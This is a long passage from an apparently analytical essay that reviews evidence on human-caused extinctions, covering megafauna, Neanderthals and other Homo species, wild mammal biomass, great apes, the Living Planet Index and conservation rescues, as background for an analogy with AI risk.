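A study of elephants and their extinct relatives points the same way. Torsten Hauffe, Daniele Silvestro and Juan Cantalapiedra used a neural network to weigh 17 possible influences on the group's survival, and found that the presence of humans had the largest effect on the extinction rate (Yirka 2024, *AI-assisted analysis suggests elephant-like species extinction rates grew when humans arrived*). The rate began to rise soon after early humans appeared about 1.8 million years ago, and rose faster after modern humans appeared 129,000 years ago. This fits the idea that more capable hominins did more damage, but modern humans differed from earlier ones in numbers, range and weapons as well as intelligence.

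### The case against early hominins

Hominins probably did not start the decline of Africa's megaherbivores. Faith, Rowan and colleagues (2018), in *Plio-Pleistocene decline of African megaherbivores*, examined plant-eating mammals in eastern Africa over the past seven million years. The megaherbivores' decline began about 4.6 million years ago, according to the Natural History Museum of Utah (2018), when hominins were still ape-like and ate mostly plants. As Arizona State University's *Human ancestors not to blame for extinctions of early giant African mammals* (2018) explains, carbon dioxide was falling, and tropical grasses cope with low carbon dioxide better than trees do. Many of the lost giants ate leaves from trees, so they probably died out because they lost their food.

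*Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse* (Cantalapiedra, Lazagabaster and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to 396 species of hoofed mammals, elephants and their relatives over 23 million years. It dates the start of the megaherbivores' decline to about four million years ago, close to Faith's estimate. Press coverage put the start at 7.2 million years ago, but in the paper that is when species formation and extinction both sped up among African plant-eaters generally.

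Their main finding is that the giants dwindled mostly because they produced few new species. At the driest times, species lighter than 45 kg had an extinction rate about 15% higher than species over 1,000 kg, but they formed new species 2.2 times as fast. If each group started with 100 species, the small animals might lose 46 and gain 33 over some period, leaving 87, while the giants might lose 40 and gain 15, leaving 75. The giants would end up with fewer species even though fewer of them had died out. A falling number of species therefore does not prove that anything was killing them unusually fast.

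A drying climate explained a threefold rise in extinction rates across plant-eaters of all sizes. Cantalapiedra's team found no sign that large African species were more likely to die out than small ones, even over the last 130,000 years. Elsewhere, a strong bias towards large animals in extinctions is one sign of human hunting, so its absence in Africa is evidence against people being the main cause of the losses there.

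But the team did not include hominins among the possible causes in its model. Any damage they did could have shown up as an effect of drying, which increased sharply about 2.6 million years ago, while hominin brains were growing and stone tools were spreading. Silvestro, Hauffe and Cantalapiedra worked on both this study and the earlier one on elephants' relatives. The results differ partly because only the earlier model included hominins as a possible cause, and partly because the later study covered only Africa.

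Faith's result is stronger evidence against blaming early hominins, because the decline of the giant plant-eaters began before hominins could hunt large animals. It does not directly contradict Faurby's result, which concerns meat-eaters. Faurby and colleagues argue that sabre-toothed cats mostly ate medium-sized prey, so the loss of the giants should not have starved them. But if a drying climate was killing off plant-eaters of every size, large carnivores would have had fewer kinds of prey whatever hominins did. Early hominins probably had little effect on the giants. They may have harmed the carnivores they competed with, but this is unproven.

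Islands provide another test, because their animals should have been especially vulnerable to any capable newcomer. In 2021 Julien Louys and colleagues reviewed islands that hominins, including early *Homo sapiens*, reached during the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago. They found no general wave of extinctions after hominins arrived. Old island fossils are scarce and hard to date, so some extinctions may have gone unnoticed. Still, the contrast with New Zealand and Tonga is striking, and differences in brain size cannot explain all of it, since some of the early arrivals were *Homo sapiens*.

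That last comparison best separates the effect of brains from that of technology. The two developed together over millions of years, but *Homo sapiens* has had roughly modern brains for more than 100,000 years, and its effect on other species has varied enormously in that time. Differences in individual intelligence explain that variation poorly. People hunted large animals in southern Africa for a quarter of a million years without wiping out most of them. In South America, the losses followed the spread of a new spear point, and on remote islands they began only after people had ocean-going canoes to get there.

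### What bigger brains did for the victims

If animals died out because people outsmarted them, more intelligent species should have survived more often. Jacob Dembitzer and colleagues found some support for this in 2022, reporting that Late Quaternary mammals with small brains for their body size were more likely to have died out. A larger brain might have helped an animal learn that people were dangerous, or find new food when the climate changed.

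The finding is suggestive, but ground sloths and the giant marsupials had small brains and also lived on continents where hominins were new. A comparison across continents risks confusing the effect of small brains with the effect of inexperience with hominins. The differences among these animals are also small compared with the gap between any of them and a human. An animal could survive its hunters without understanding them, as long as it learned to run away.

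Living mammals show the opposite pattern. Inside Science's *Big Brains Help Humans, May Spell Bad News For Other Mammals* (2016) reports a study by Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer, Manuela Gonzalez-Suarez and others of 474 species, about a tenth of living mammals. Species with larger brains for their body size were at greater risk of extinction, as rated by the Red List. The effect was indirect, through slower reproduction. Brains use a lot of energy, so larger-brained mammals tend to have fewer young, carry them longer and wean them later, and their populations therefore take longer to recover from losses.

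Both results can be true, because a large brain helps a species avoid some threats but slows its population growth, and which effect matters more depends on the threat. Suppose a small-brained species can grow by 10% a year and a larger-brained one by only 5%. If hunters with spears kill 12% of the small-brained species each year, but only 4% of the larger-brained one because it has learned to avoid them, only the larger-brained species survives. If rifles, snares and cleared forest instead kill 6% of both each year, because caution no longer helps, only the small-brained species survives.

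Susanne Shultz, an evolutionary biologist not involved in the study, similarly told Inside Science that "no amount of clever thinking" can rescue small, fragmented and heavily exploited populations. The two studies also sampled different animals. Gonzalez-Voyer's team could include only species that had survived the earlier extinctions, and many of the small-brained species that coped worst with people were already gone. Blackburn's team found a similar effect on islands, where the share of birds now under threat no longer rises with the number of introduced predators, apparently because the most vulnerable birds have already died out.

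The disadvantage of large brains does not seem to apply to birds, whose young develop in eggs. Among mammals, this disadvantage means that species closer to humans in intelligence are not generally safer from them. Chimpanzees and gorillas are endangered largely because they breed slowly and people want their forests.

### Culture, diet and dispersal

A rival explanation is that human impact came from accumulated culture, cooperation, a broad diet and the ability to spread. One objection is that these are intelligence in practice, so they are not an alternative to it. People could cross oceans because they could plan and build boats, and they could eat almost anything because they had learned to cook, fish and remove poisons from plants.

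The objection is partly right. No animal without something like human intelligence has built a boat, so intelligence was probably necessary for people to reach Hawaii or New Zealand. It was also necessary for culture to accumulate, as Bostrom argues. But the Polynesian voyaging canoe took many generations of builders and sailors to develop, and equally intelligent people elsewhere had nothing like it. A measure of individual intelligence would not have predicted which of these peoples would reach New Zealand.

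Some of the other traits also occur in species without much intelligence. Wolves and ants cooperate, rats eat a wide range of foods, and the chytrid fungus lives on hundreds of host species. The table lists these traits alongside the damage.

| Species | New to its victims | Broad diet or many hosts | Individual intelligence | Extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the Americas, Australia and on remote islands | Yes | Yes | Very high | Many |
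| People in Africa before recent centuries | No | Yes | Very high | Few, and the cause is unclear |
| Rats and cats on islands | Yes | Yes | Moderate | Dozens, with other causes |
| Brown tree snake on Guam | Yes | Yes | Low | Mostly local |
| Chytrid fungus in Australia and the Americas | Yes | Yes | None | Up to about 90, disputed |
| Chimpanzees, elephants and dolphins | No | Varies | High | None known |

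Heavy losses are more closely associated with a species being new to an area than with its intelligence. But the table lists the worst newcomers and leaves out the many introduced species that have wiped out nothing, so being new and having a broad diet are not enough. A newcomer also has to be able to kill its victims faster than they can breed.

The case that human intelligence was the cause is strongest for the largest animals. Island species make up 80% of the threatened species that introduced predators harm, according to Deakin University, and rats and cats mostly kill small animals. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* finds that they do much of their damage by eating eggs and chicks in the nest. People are the only newcomers that probably wiped out elephant-sized animals, and they probably did so on more than one continent. They needed weapons, cooperation and shared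 knowledge of animal behavior, all of which depended on human minds.

People therefore seem to have caused many extinctions partly because they were intelligent, if intelligence includes the culture it made possible. It is much less accurate to say that animals died out because they were less intelligent than people. Most species were less intelligent than people, including the great majority that survived, and lower intelligence does not explain why a fungus killed frogs.

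More intelligent species do not typically drive less intelligent ones to extinction. Most of the intelligent animals have caused no known extinctions, and unintelligent ones have caused many. One can still defend the narrower claim that a species with accumulating culture wipes out many of the largest animals when it spreads into places where they have never met it.

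## Neanderthals and other human species

Neanderthals made stone tools, hunted large animals and lived in Eurasia for at least 300,000 years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of *Homo sapiens* spreading into Europe. Neanderthals and the other lost human species are arguably a closer comparison for people facing AI than mammoths or moa are, because these humans were intelligent and relied on the same game, plants and shelter as *Homo sapiens*. People and elephants, by contrast, mostly need different things. AI systems that needed land and energy might also compete with people more directly than people compete with elephants.

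### When each species disappeared

At least five other human species lived within roughly the last 120,000 years, but only the Neanderthals have a well-dated end.

| Species | Known from | Youngest good evidence | Quality of the end date | Met *Homo sapiens*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Europe, western and central Asia | About 40,000 years ago | Good in western Europe | Yes, they interbred |
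| Denisovans | Siberia, Tibet, East Asia | 48,000–32,000 years ago | Poor | Yes, they interbred |
| *Homo floresiensis* | Flores, Indonesia | Bones 60,000 years old, tools 50,000 | Fair for one cave | Possibly |
| *Homo luzonensis* | Luzon, Philippines | At least 50,000 years ago | Very poor | Unknown |
| Late *Homo erectus* | Java, Indonesia | 117,000–108,000 years ago | Fair for one site | Probably not |

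The date of the Neanderthals' extinction is reliable because researchers have dated many sites and dealt with contamination. In 2014, Tom Higham and colleagues dated about 40 sites and put the extinction between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. Some Neanderthal bones from Spy in Belgium had seemed several thousand years younger. In 2021, Thibaut Devièse and colleagues redated them using hydroxyproline, an amino acid that gives cleaner results, and found that Neanderthals had left the region by about 40,600 years ago. One of the bones was contaminated with cattle DNA, probably from glue.

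The discoverers of *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall, thought it had survived until about 12,000 years ago, which would have meant tens of thousands of years alongside *Homo sapiens*. In 2016 they found that they had misread the layers of the cave where its bones lay, and the revised dates removed most of that overlap. Michael Gagan and colleagues reported in 2025 that rainfall near the cave fell for thousands of years before the date of the last known bones, so drought is now a serious alternative to human arrival as an explanation for the extinction.

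Denisovans are known mostly from DNA. In 2025 researchers identified a skull from Harbin in China and a jaw from the seabed off Taiwan as Denisovan. These fossils show how widely the species ranged, but not when it died out. The skull is at least 146,000 years old, and the jaw could be from either of two periods more than 50,000 years apart. With so few fossils, the species could have survived for tens of thousands of years after the youngest one.

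### The overlap in Europe

Higham's team estimated that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* overlapped in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years. Later finds of early *Homo sapiens* have lengthened that estimate. Live Science's *Some of the last surviving Neanderthals were remarkably diverse* (2026) gives up to 500 generations, or about 13,500 years if a generation lasts 27 years. In any one valley, the two may have overlapped for far less time or not at all. Archaeology Magazine describes a University of Cologne model of the Iberian Peninsula in which the two populations never met in most simulations, and the Neanderthals were very sensitive to swings between cold and warm periods.

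In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) analysed ten new and 49 older sequences of Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child. Neanderthals had retreated to what is now southwestern France about 75,000 years ago, and after 65,000 years ago the descendants of this one group spread across Europe and replaced the other lineages. Before Neanderthals went extinct, their numbers fell sharply from about 45,000 years ago and reached a minimum around 42,000 years ago, according to the Institute of Natural Sciences' *Europe’s Late Neanderthals descended from a single population*.

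In the other study, Alba Bossoms Mesa and colleagues recovered DNA from 27 Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France. Researchers had wondered whether inbreeding doomed the whole species, because small, inbred groups had been found in Siberia, at the edge of its range. Many of the Neanderthals from Belgium and France showed little sign of inbreeding, and the one high-quality genome was no less diverse than those of earlier Neanderthals.

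The two results are compatible, although the University of Tübingen's *Europe’s Late Neanderthals descended from a single population* (2026) reports little diversity before Neanderthals died out. Mitochondrial DNA traces only the female line, and earlier Neanderthals were not very diverse either. A population can also lose most of its members within a few thousand years without becoming badly inbred. Together the studies suggest that Neanderthals declined quickly at about the time *Homo sapiens* was arriving, and that inbreeding was at most a minor cause in northwestern Europe.

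### Competition

In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, Timmermann (2020) simulated Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* moving across Eurasia as temperature, rainfall and vegetation changed. The two species ate the same food, and a small fraction interbred. He ran the simulation with and without abrupt climate change, interbreeding and competition. The simulated Neanderthals died out at a realistic time only if *Homo sapiens* was considerably better at exploiting scarce food. Rapid climate change mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not cause the extinction as a whole.

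Timmermann called the Neanderthals' extinction "the first major extinction caused by our own species". The model does not show what advantage our species had. According to the IBS Center for Climate Physics, which Timmermann directs, it could have been better hunting, resistance to disease or having more children. Of these, only better hunting has much to do with intelligence.

The advantage need not have been large if the two species depended on the same food. Suppose they start with equal numbers and *Homo sapiens* grows 1% faster per generation. Neanderthals fall to one for every hundred *Homo sapiens* after about 460 generations, or roughly 12,500 years, since 1.01^460 is about 100. With a 3% advantage, it takes about 156 generations, or 4,200 years. Timmermann's model required a bigger difference, but it also had to reproduce where and when Neanderthals vanished in a changing landscape.

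Small changes in survival rates can matter just as much. In *Living on the edge*, a 2019 demographic model, Neanderthals died out within 2,000 years when survival among the youngest children fell by less than 1.5%, and in about 10,000 years when it fell by 0.4%. The same work counts against a single great epidemic as the cause. A 10% fall in infant survival would have ended the species much faster than the archaeological record suggests, and Neanderthals lived too far apart for a disease to reach all of them easily.

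### The bad luck of small populations

*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) examines whether Neanderthals could have died out without a competitor. The researchers gave their simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, so nothing in the model made them inferior to *Homo sapiens*. They simulated groups of 50 to 5,000 people for 10,000 years. Estimates of the real population range from 5,000 to 70,000.

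Inbreeding alone was rarely enough to cause extinction. Even using the highest estimate of its harm in living people, only groups of 50 were at risk. If the species had consisted of a hundred such groups, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of dying out, the chance of all of them dying out would be 1 in 10^100.

What mattered more was the Allee effect, the tendency of small populations to breed less successfully because mates and helpers are scarce. Vaesen's team used

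E = p₀ × N/(N + A).

E is the share of women who give birth in a year, p₀ is that share in a very large population, N is the population and A is how strongly small numbers reduce births. In the model, p₀ is 0.33, or one birth every three years. A population of 1,000 died out in all ten runs once A reached 301. E is then 0.33 × 1,000/1,301, or about 0.25, which is one birth every four years. Average birth intervals among hunter-gatherers today range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so the four-year interval that led to extinction in the model would not have looked unusual.

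That comparison makes extinction seem easier than it was. A group with four years between births can persist if enough of its children survive, but the model used fixed death rates at which a four-year gap was too long. Nobody has measured A for Neanderthals or for living people. The simulations therefore show only that small numbers and bad luck could have been enough to cause the extinction.

Timing is also a problem for an explanation based on luck alone. If Neanderthals were equally likely to die out at any point in 300,000 years, the chance of it happening in the 14,000 or so years when *Homo sapiens* was also in Europe is below 5%. Vaesen and colleagues answer this well by suggesting that *Homo sapiens* may have settled between Neanderthal groups and cut them off from each other, and so contributed to the extinction without being better at anything.

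Newer work supports this idea. In *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026) mapped the habitats suitable for each species and found that the Neanderthals' were less well connected. Ariane Burke told ScienceAlert that networks between groups "act as a safety net", because people can share information or move to a neighbour's territory in a crisis.

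In November 2026 Marco Vidal-Cordasco, Guillermo Rodríguez-Gómez and Ana Marín-Arroyo published a model of Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago. According to RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales*, they combined climate simulations with records of available prey and concluded that the spread of *Homo sapiens* could have prevented Neanderthals from recovering from setbacks. *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*, apparently an earlier version of the work, reports that *Homo sapiens* raised the Neanderthals' risk of extinction even without a selective advantage.

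*What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) reports that 12,982 of the simulations fell into one category, and that Neanderthals died out in 98.2% of those. They therefore died out in at least 82% of all runs. That figure is not the probability that Neanderthals would die out, because the researchers chose which conditions to simulate. The more useful result is that climate rarely drove Neanderthals to extinction in the simulations unless the *Homo sapiens* population grew large.

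### Climate

Pasquale Raia and colleagues made the main case for climate as the cause of these extinctions in 2020. They combined 2,754 archaeological records with a reconstruction of past climates to estimate the range of climates in which each species of *Homo* could live. *Homo erectus*, *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals all lost a significant part of their climatic range just before they died out, although the area they occupied did not shrink. Raia's team concluded that climate change was the primary cause of extinction in *Homo*, and that competition with *Homo sapiens* probably made things worse for Neanderthals.

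This is reasonable evidence that human species could die out without *Homo sapiens* contributing, particularly for the first two. It is less convincing for the Neanderthals, who had survived earlier climate swings, some more severe than those around 40,000 years ago. In simulations by Timmermann and by Vidal-Cordasco's team, climate was not enough to explain their extinction across the continent. Estimates of a species' climatic range also depend on where archaeologists have found its remains, and few sites date from near the time of extinction.

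The Neanderthals had survived so much before *Homo sapiens* arrived that the newcomers very probably helped cause their extinction. How they did so is much less clear. Models differ on whether the newcomers needed an advantage to replace the Neanderthals, and the fossils are compatible with either answer.

### Whether Neanderthals were less intelligent

The popular image of Neanderthals as brutes owes a lot to a flawed reconstruction of one old man's skeleton, according to Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals*. Opinion has since changed considerably. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* lists evidence of flexible diets, symbolic behaviour and complex technology, which complicates the idea that *Homo sapiens* simply outcompeted them. In 2025 archaeologists reported signs of deliberate fire-making about 400,000 years ago at Barnham in England,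 probably by early Neanderthals.

Some evidence still suggests that *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals differed in intelligence. *Homo sapiens* left much more art and ornament, and may have had better projectile weapons. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues found that the version of the gene TKTL1 carried by nearly all living people produces more neurons in laboratory tissue than the older version, which Neanderthals carried. But a few living people have the older version with no obvious effect, and we can infer little about a whole brain from one gene.

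Archaeologists can show that a species was at least clever enough to make what it left behind, but they cannot easily show that it was incapable of more. *Homo sapiens* in the Near East, whose brains were close to our own, made much the same stone tools as Neanderthals for tens of thousands of years. Larger and better connected populations also tend to keep and spread more inventions, so a richer set of tools may reflect population size rather than ability. The 1% growth advantage from the earlier example could come from warmer clothing or slightly earlier weaning, which would leave almost no trace.

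Some of the first *Homo sapiens* in Europe died out too. Genomes from Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia, about 45,000 years old, belong to a branch that left no descendants among living people. Its members were modern humans, so a lack of modern human intelligence does not explain why it died out.

Neanderthals are therefore poor evidence that the more intelligent species wins, because nobody has shown a large gap in intelligence between them and modern humans. They are better evidence that intelligence does not protect a species from a newcomer that needs the same resources, though even this conclusion calls for some caution. *News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties* (Sahlins and Osborne, 2026) describes how theories about the Neanderthals' extinction often reflect the fears of the society that produced them, and a comparison with AI could easily be the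 next example.

### Extinct or absorbed

Most people outside Africa get about 1% to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Different people carry different pieces, and together these pieces make up between a fifth and a half of the Neanderthal genome. One could say that Neanderthals merged with our species instead of dying out.

Andrea Amadei, Giulia Lin and Simone Fattorini have modelled such a merger. The Debrief reports that small, repeated waves of *Homo sapiens* joining Neanderthal populations could have replaced almost all Neanderthal genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years. In a simplified calculation where 1% of the parents in each generation are newcomers, the Neanderthal share of the genes falls to 0.99^400, or about 2%, after 400 generations, which is a little over 10,000 years. This replacement does not require anyone to die early or have fewer children.

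But this would have left visible traces in late Neanderthals. After 100 generations at the same rate, 63% of their genes would have come from *Homo sapiens*. Bossoms Mesa's team found no recent *Homo sapiens* DNA in the Neanderthals of Belgium and France, and no one has yet confirmed a Neanderthal anywhere with a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor. Several early *Homo sapiens*, however, had a Neanderthal ancestor only a few generations back.

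This one-way pattern might mean that mixed children grew up in *Homo sapiens* groups. Carles Lalueza-Fox, who was not part of the study, suspects that *Homo sapiens* accepted such children and Neanderthals did not. Neanderthal groups were already small, so losing children through absorption could have hastened their collapse. Other possible explanations for the pattern are that hybrids were less fertile or that the DNA sample is too small to include the exceptions.

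Neanderthals should count as extinct, because the last member of a Neanderthal population died about 40,000 years ago and inherited fragments of DNA do not amount to a surviving species. Denisovans should count as extinct for the same reason, although some people in New Guinea and the Philippines carry more DNA from Denisovans than anyone carries from Neanderthals. The judgement would be different if most members of either species had left descendants in a mixed population, which is harder to rule out for Denisovans.

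### The base rate for human species

Researchers have named about 18 species of *Homo*, though they disagree about several. If Neanderthals are the only one that *Homo sapiens* may have driven extinct, the base rate is 1 in 18, or about 6%. This is close to the 5.8% for all mammal species, so a reader might conclude that the human cases add nothing to the mammal data.

But most of the 18 never met *Homo sapiens*. *Homo habilis*, for example, died out more than a million years before *Homo sapiens* existed. The table gives the share under different choices of which species to count. The low figure includes only the Neanderthals as driven to extinction by *Homo sapiens*. The high figure adds the Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis* in rows that count them.

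| Species counted | Number | Low reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All named species of *Homo* | About 18 | 6% | 22% |
| Others alive in the last 120,000 years | 5 | 20% | 80% |
| Others that may have met *Homo sapiens* | 4 | 25% | 100% |
| Others known to have met *Homo sapiens* | 2 | 50% | 100% |

Even the low reading could be too high, since Vaesen's model allows for an extinction in which *Homo sapiens* played no part. Choosing the genus *Homo* also partly determines the result. Only one of its species is alive, so all the others were bound to count as extinct, and only the cause is in question.

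The bottom row is the relevant one for close competitors, and it deserves more weight than 1 in 18 suggests because their needs overlapped so much with the newcomers'. But it has only two cases, both involving the same newcomer. Someone who puts the chance that *Homo sapiens* was a necessary cause at 80% for Neanderthals and 50% for Denisovans gets an average of 65%. Most of the doubt in that figure comes from the Denisovans. It could change a great deal if one well-dated site showed that Denisovans were gone before *Homo sapiens* arrived, or that the two lived side by side for 20,000 years.

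## What happened to the species that survived

The Neanderthals died out, but about 94% of the mammal species alive 126,000 years ago survive, including chimpanzees and bonobos, the closest living relatives of *Homo sapiens*. The survivors all count equally in an extinction tally, but they have fared very differently. Many lost most of their numbers and range, a few became livestock or pets, some thrive around people, some exist only because people protect them, and many seem hardly affected.

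### How little of the mammal world is still wild

Wild mammals make up about 5% of the total mass of the world's mammals, people 36%, and livestock and pets 59%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The figures come mainly from Lior Greenspoon, Ron Milo and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel.

The total mass of wild mammals, on land and at sea, has fallen by about 70% since 1850, from 200 million tonnes to 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). The mass of marine mammals fell from 130 million tonnes to 40 million, largely because of industrial whaling. In 1850, African elephants alone weighed roughly as much as all wild land mammals do now.

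Estimates for land mammals go back further:

| Date | Wild land mammals (million tonnes) | People and domestic mammals (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | Almost none |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 | Very little |
| 1850 | 50 | 200 |
| Today | 20 | About 1,050 |

By these figures, the total mass of wild land mammals fell by 30 million tonnes while most of the megafauna were dying out, and by another 70 million tonnes afterwards, mostly through declines in species that still exist. The oldest figures are very uncertain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that plant-eaters may once have been more abundant than researchers assume, in which case the early loss was larger.

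The modern figures are much more reliable for people and livestock than for wild animals. Greenspoon's team multiplied 7.95 billion people by an average of 50 kg, and used United Nations livestock counts with typical weights for each region. For wild land mammals, they had total population estimates for only about 6% of species and used a statistical model for the rest. These species include most of the heaviest and most numerous animals, so the 6% dominate the total.

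Luca Santini and colleagues objected to this method and proposed multiplying local population densities by the size of each species' range. That gives 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that researchers tend to study animals where they are common. Santini's method would mean that eastern grey kangaroos outnumber people in Australia by 20 to 1 and that there are ten times as many blue wildebeest as the accepted number. The reply is convincing, but the dispute matters little here because using 55 million tonnes would raise the wild share of all mammal mass only to about 8%.

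People have taken over land as well. Livestock occupies more than a quarter of the Earth's land surface, not counting cities and logged forests, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*. In Kenya's rangelands, the numbers of 18 common wild species fell by an average of 68% between 1977 and 2016, while the number of sheep and goats rose by 76% (*Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya*). None of the 18 species went extinct, and the two trends do not prove that livestock displaced the wildlife.

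Range losses can be just as severe. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compared where mammals now live in a dry forest region of Brazil with modelled estimates of where they could once have lived. Of 51 species, 37 had lost more than half of their range there. The average mass of mammals at a site had fallen by 77%. The sites with the most animals left were in protected areas.

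### Livestock, deer and rats

The world's cattle together weigh about 20 times as much as all wild land mammals. By numbers alone, they are one of the most successful large animals that have ever lived. But their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627, and people decide where cattle live, whether they breed and when they die. Domestic animals are the clearest case of species that are numerous but have almost no control over their future. People have domesticated a few dozen mammal species at most, which is a small share of the total.

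Poultry probably outweigh wild birds too. Poultry weigh about 30 million tonnes in total, while estimates for wild birds are 5 million or 24 million tonnes, depending on the method.

Other species have done well without anyone planning it. Deer and boar make up almost half the mass of wild land mammals, according to Our World in Data. Pérez-González (2024), in *Evolution, Ecology and Management of Wild Boar and Deer*, writes that their order, the even-toed hoofed mammals, is prone to becoming so abundant that it harms farming, transport and public health. People often struggle to limit their numbers. Even deliberate eradication can fail, as it did with introduced mice on Gough Island and rats on Henderson Island.

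### The great apes

Bostrom and Russell used gorillas as their example of a species whose fate depends on a more intelligent one. All seven great ape species are Endangered or Critically Endangered, according to a report to CITES, the treaty on trade in wild species.

| Species | Red List status | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Western gorilla | Critically Endangered | Low hundreds of thousands |
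| Chimpanzee | Endangered | Low hundreds of thousands |
| Bornean orangutan | Critically Endangered | Up to about 100,000 |
| Bonobo | Endangered | At least 15,000 |
| Sumatran orangutan | Critically Endangered | About 14,000 |
| Eastern gorilla | Critically Endangered | Fewer than 10,000 |
| Tapanuli orangutan | Critically Endangered | Fewer than 1,000 |

These numbers are rough because surveyors rarely see the apes and often count nests or rely on models instead. Even so, there are at most about a million great apes, compared with more than eight billion people.

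The apes breed slowly, and they face habitat loss, poaching, illegal trade and disease. The law protects them, but Gorilla Journal's *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018* describes enforcement as a major challenge in many countries. Where protection is intensive, it has worked. *A New IUCN Green Status Assessment on the Eastern Gorilla* (Solarz 2026) describes the first IUCN assessment of how far the eastern gorilla has recovered, which covers both subspecies. Mountain gorillas have increased after long and intensive conservation, according to Senckenberg, the German research institution where the lead author works. But they depend completely on people, and the population could collapse if the protection stopped.

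### What the Living Planet Index measures

The conservation group WWF and the Zoological Society of London publish the Living Planet Index, the best-known measure of wildlife decline. The 2026 edition reports that 35,803 monitored populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians shrank by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022.

News reports often take this average decline to mean that 73% of wild animals have disappeared, or even that 73% of species have died out. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, explains that both claims are wrong. Only half of the monitored populations declined, 43% increased, and 7% were stable.

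The confusion comes from how the index averages populations. It uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the proportional changes and takes a root, and it counts a small population as much as a large one within the same species. Suppose one population falls from 100 animals to 2, and another rises from 10,000 to 12,000. The first ends at 0.02 times its original size and the second at 1.2 times. The geometric mean is √(0.02 × 1.2), or about 0.15, so the average decline is 85%, even though one of the two populations grew and the total number of animals rose by 19%.

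A geometric mean is reasonable for tracking the average fate of populations, because a doubling and a halving cancel out. The larger worry is that errors and sparse data push the index down. *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch, 2024) gives the example of a stable population of three animals. If survey errors make it seem to rise to five in one study and fall to one in another, the index drops by about 25%.

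They also found that a single declining population of vipers had represented all the reptiles and amphibians of Europe and northern Asia in the index from 1974 to 1977. Removing its four records changed that region's overall trend from a 17% decline to a 72% rise. The index no longer uses those vipers, but similar cases remain.

The index also gives more weight to regions and groups with many species, such as the tropics, to compensate for researchers monitoring them less. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) reports a decline of 58% from 1970 to 2012 with this weighting and 20% without it. The weighting is sensible in principle, but it makes the result depend most on the places with the least data. Toszogyova and colleagues conclude that the index is a poor measure of how badly wildlife is doing, not that wildlife is doing well. The index is good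 evidence that some populations have collapsed, but it does not estimate extinctions.

### How many species people have rescued

Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, estimated that conservation prevented 28 to 48 extinctions from 1993 to 2020. Fifteen bird and mammal species died out or probably did in that time, so without conservation the number would have been 2.9 to 4.2 times as high.

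To get this range, Bolam's team looked for highly threatened species that had fallen below 250 mature animals, still faced threats and had received help, which left 39 birds and 21 mammals. Panels of 28 bird experts and 26 mammal experts then estimated, independently and anonymously, the chance that each species would have died out in the wild by 2020 if all conservation had stopped in 1993. They discussed the results and could revise their estimates. The lower figure of 28 counts species for which the median estimate was at least 90%, and the upper figure of 48 counts those above 50%. Both figures include nine species that survived only in captivity for at least part of the period.

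Nobody can check what would have happened without conservation, and all the experts were co-authors of the paper. But the method left out species that received help before becoming so rare, and *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* calls the result "almost certainly an underestimate". Even 48 species is only about 0.3% of all birds and mammals, so last-minute rescue explains very little of why most species are still here.

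For species close to extinction, however, help seems to matter a great deal. In *Inevitable fates?*, Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026) studied 141 bird and mammal species whose wild populations had fallen below 50 animals at some point since 1950.

| | Species | Recovered to at least 100 | Extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct help, such as predator control or captive breeding | 51 | 31 (61%) | 6 (12%) |
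| No direct help | 90 | 2 (2%) | 33 (37%) |

The remaining species still number fewer than 100, and some of them may already be gone. Part of the gap may arise because conservationists choose species that are easier to save, and because some species vanish before they can receive help. But these effects seem unlikely to explain all of such a large difference. The Mauritius kestrel recovered from four wild birds to several hundred after biologists had described its chances as "virtually nil".

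Protection came very late. Smith's team treats 1950 as the approximate start of modern conservation, about 500 years after the last moa died and tens of thousands of years after most of Australia's giant animals did. People had protected some animals earlier, for example through taboos and royal hunting reserves, but rarely to save a whole species. The United States passed its Endangered Species Act in 1973. *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues, 2019) found that 26 species had died out or possibly died out after the act protected them. Another 71 listed species were last seen before they were protected.

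### Whether people became kinder as they became richer

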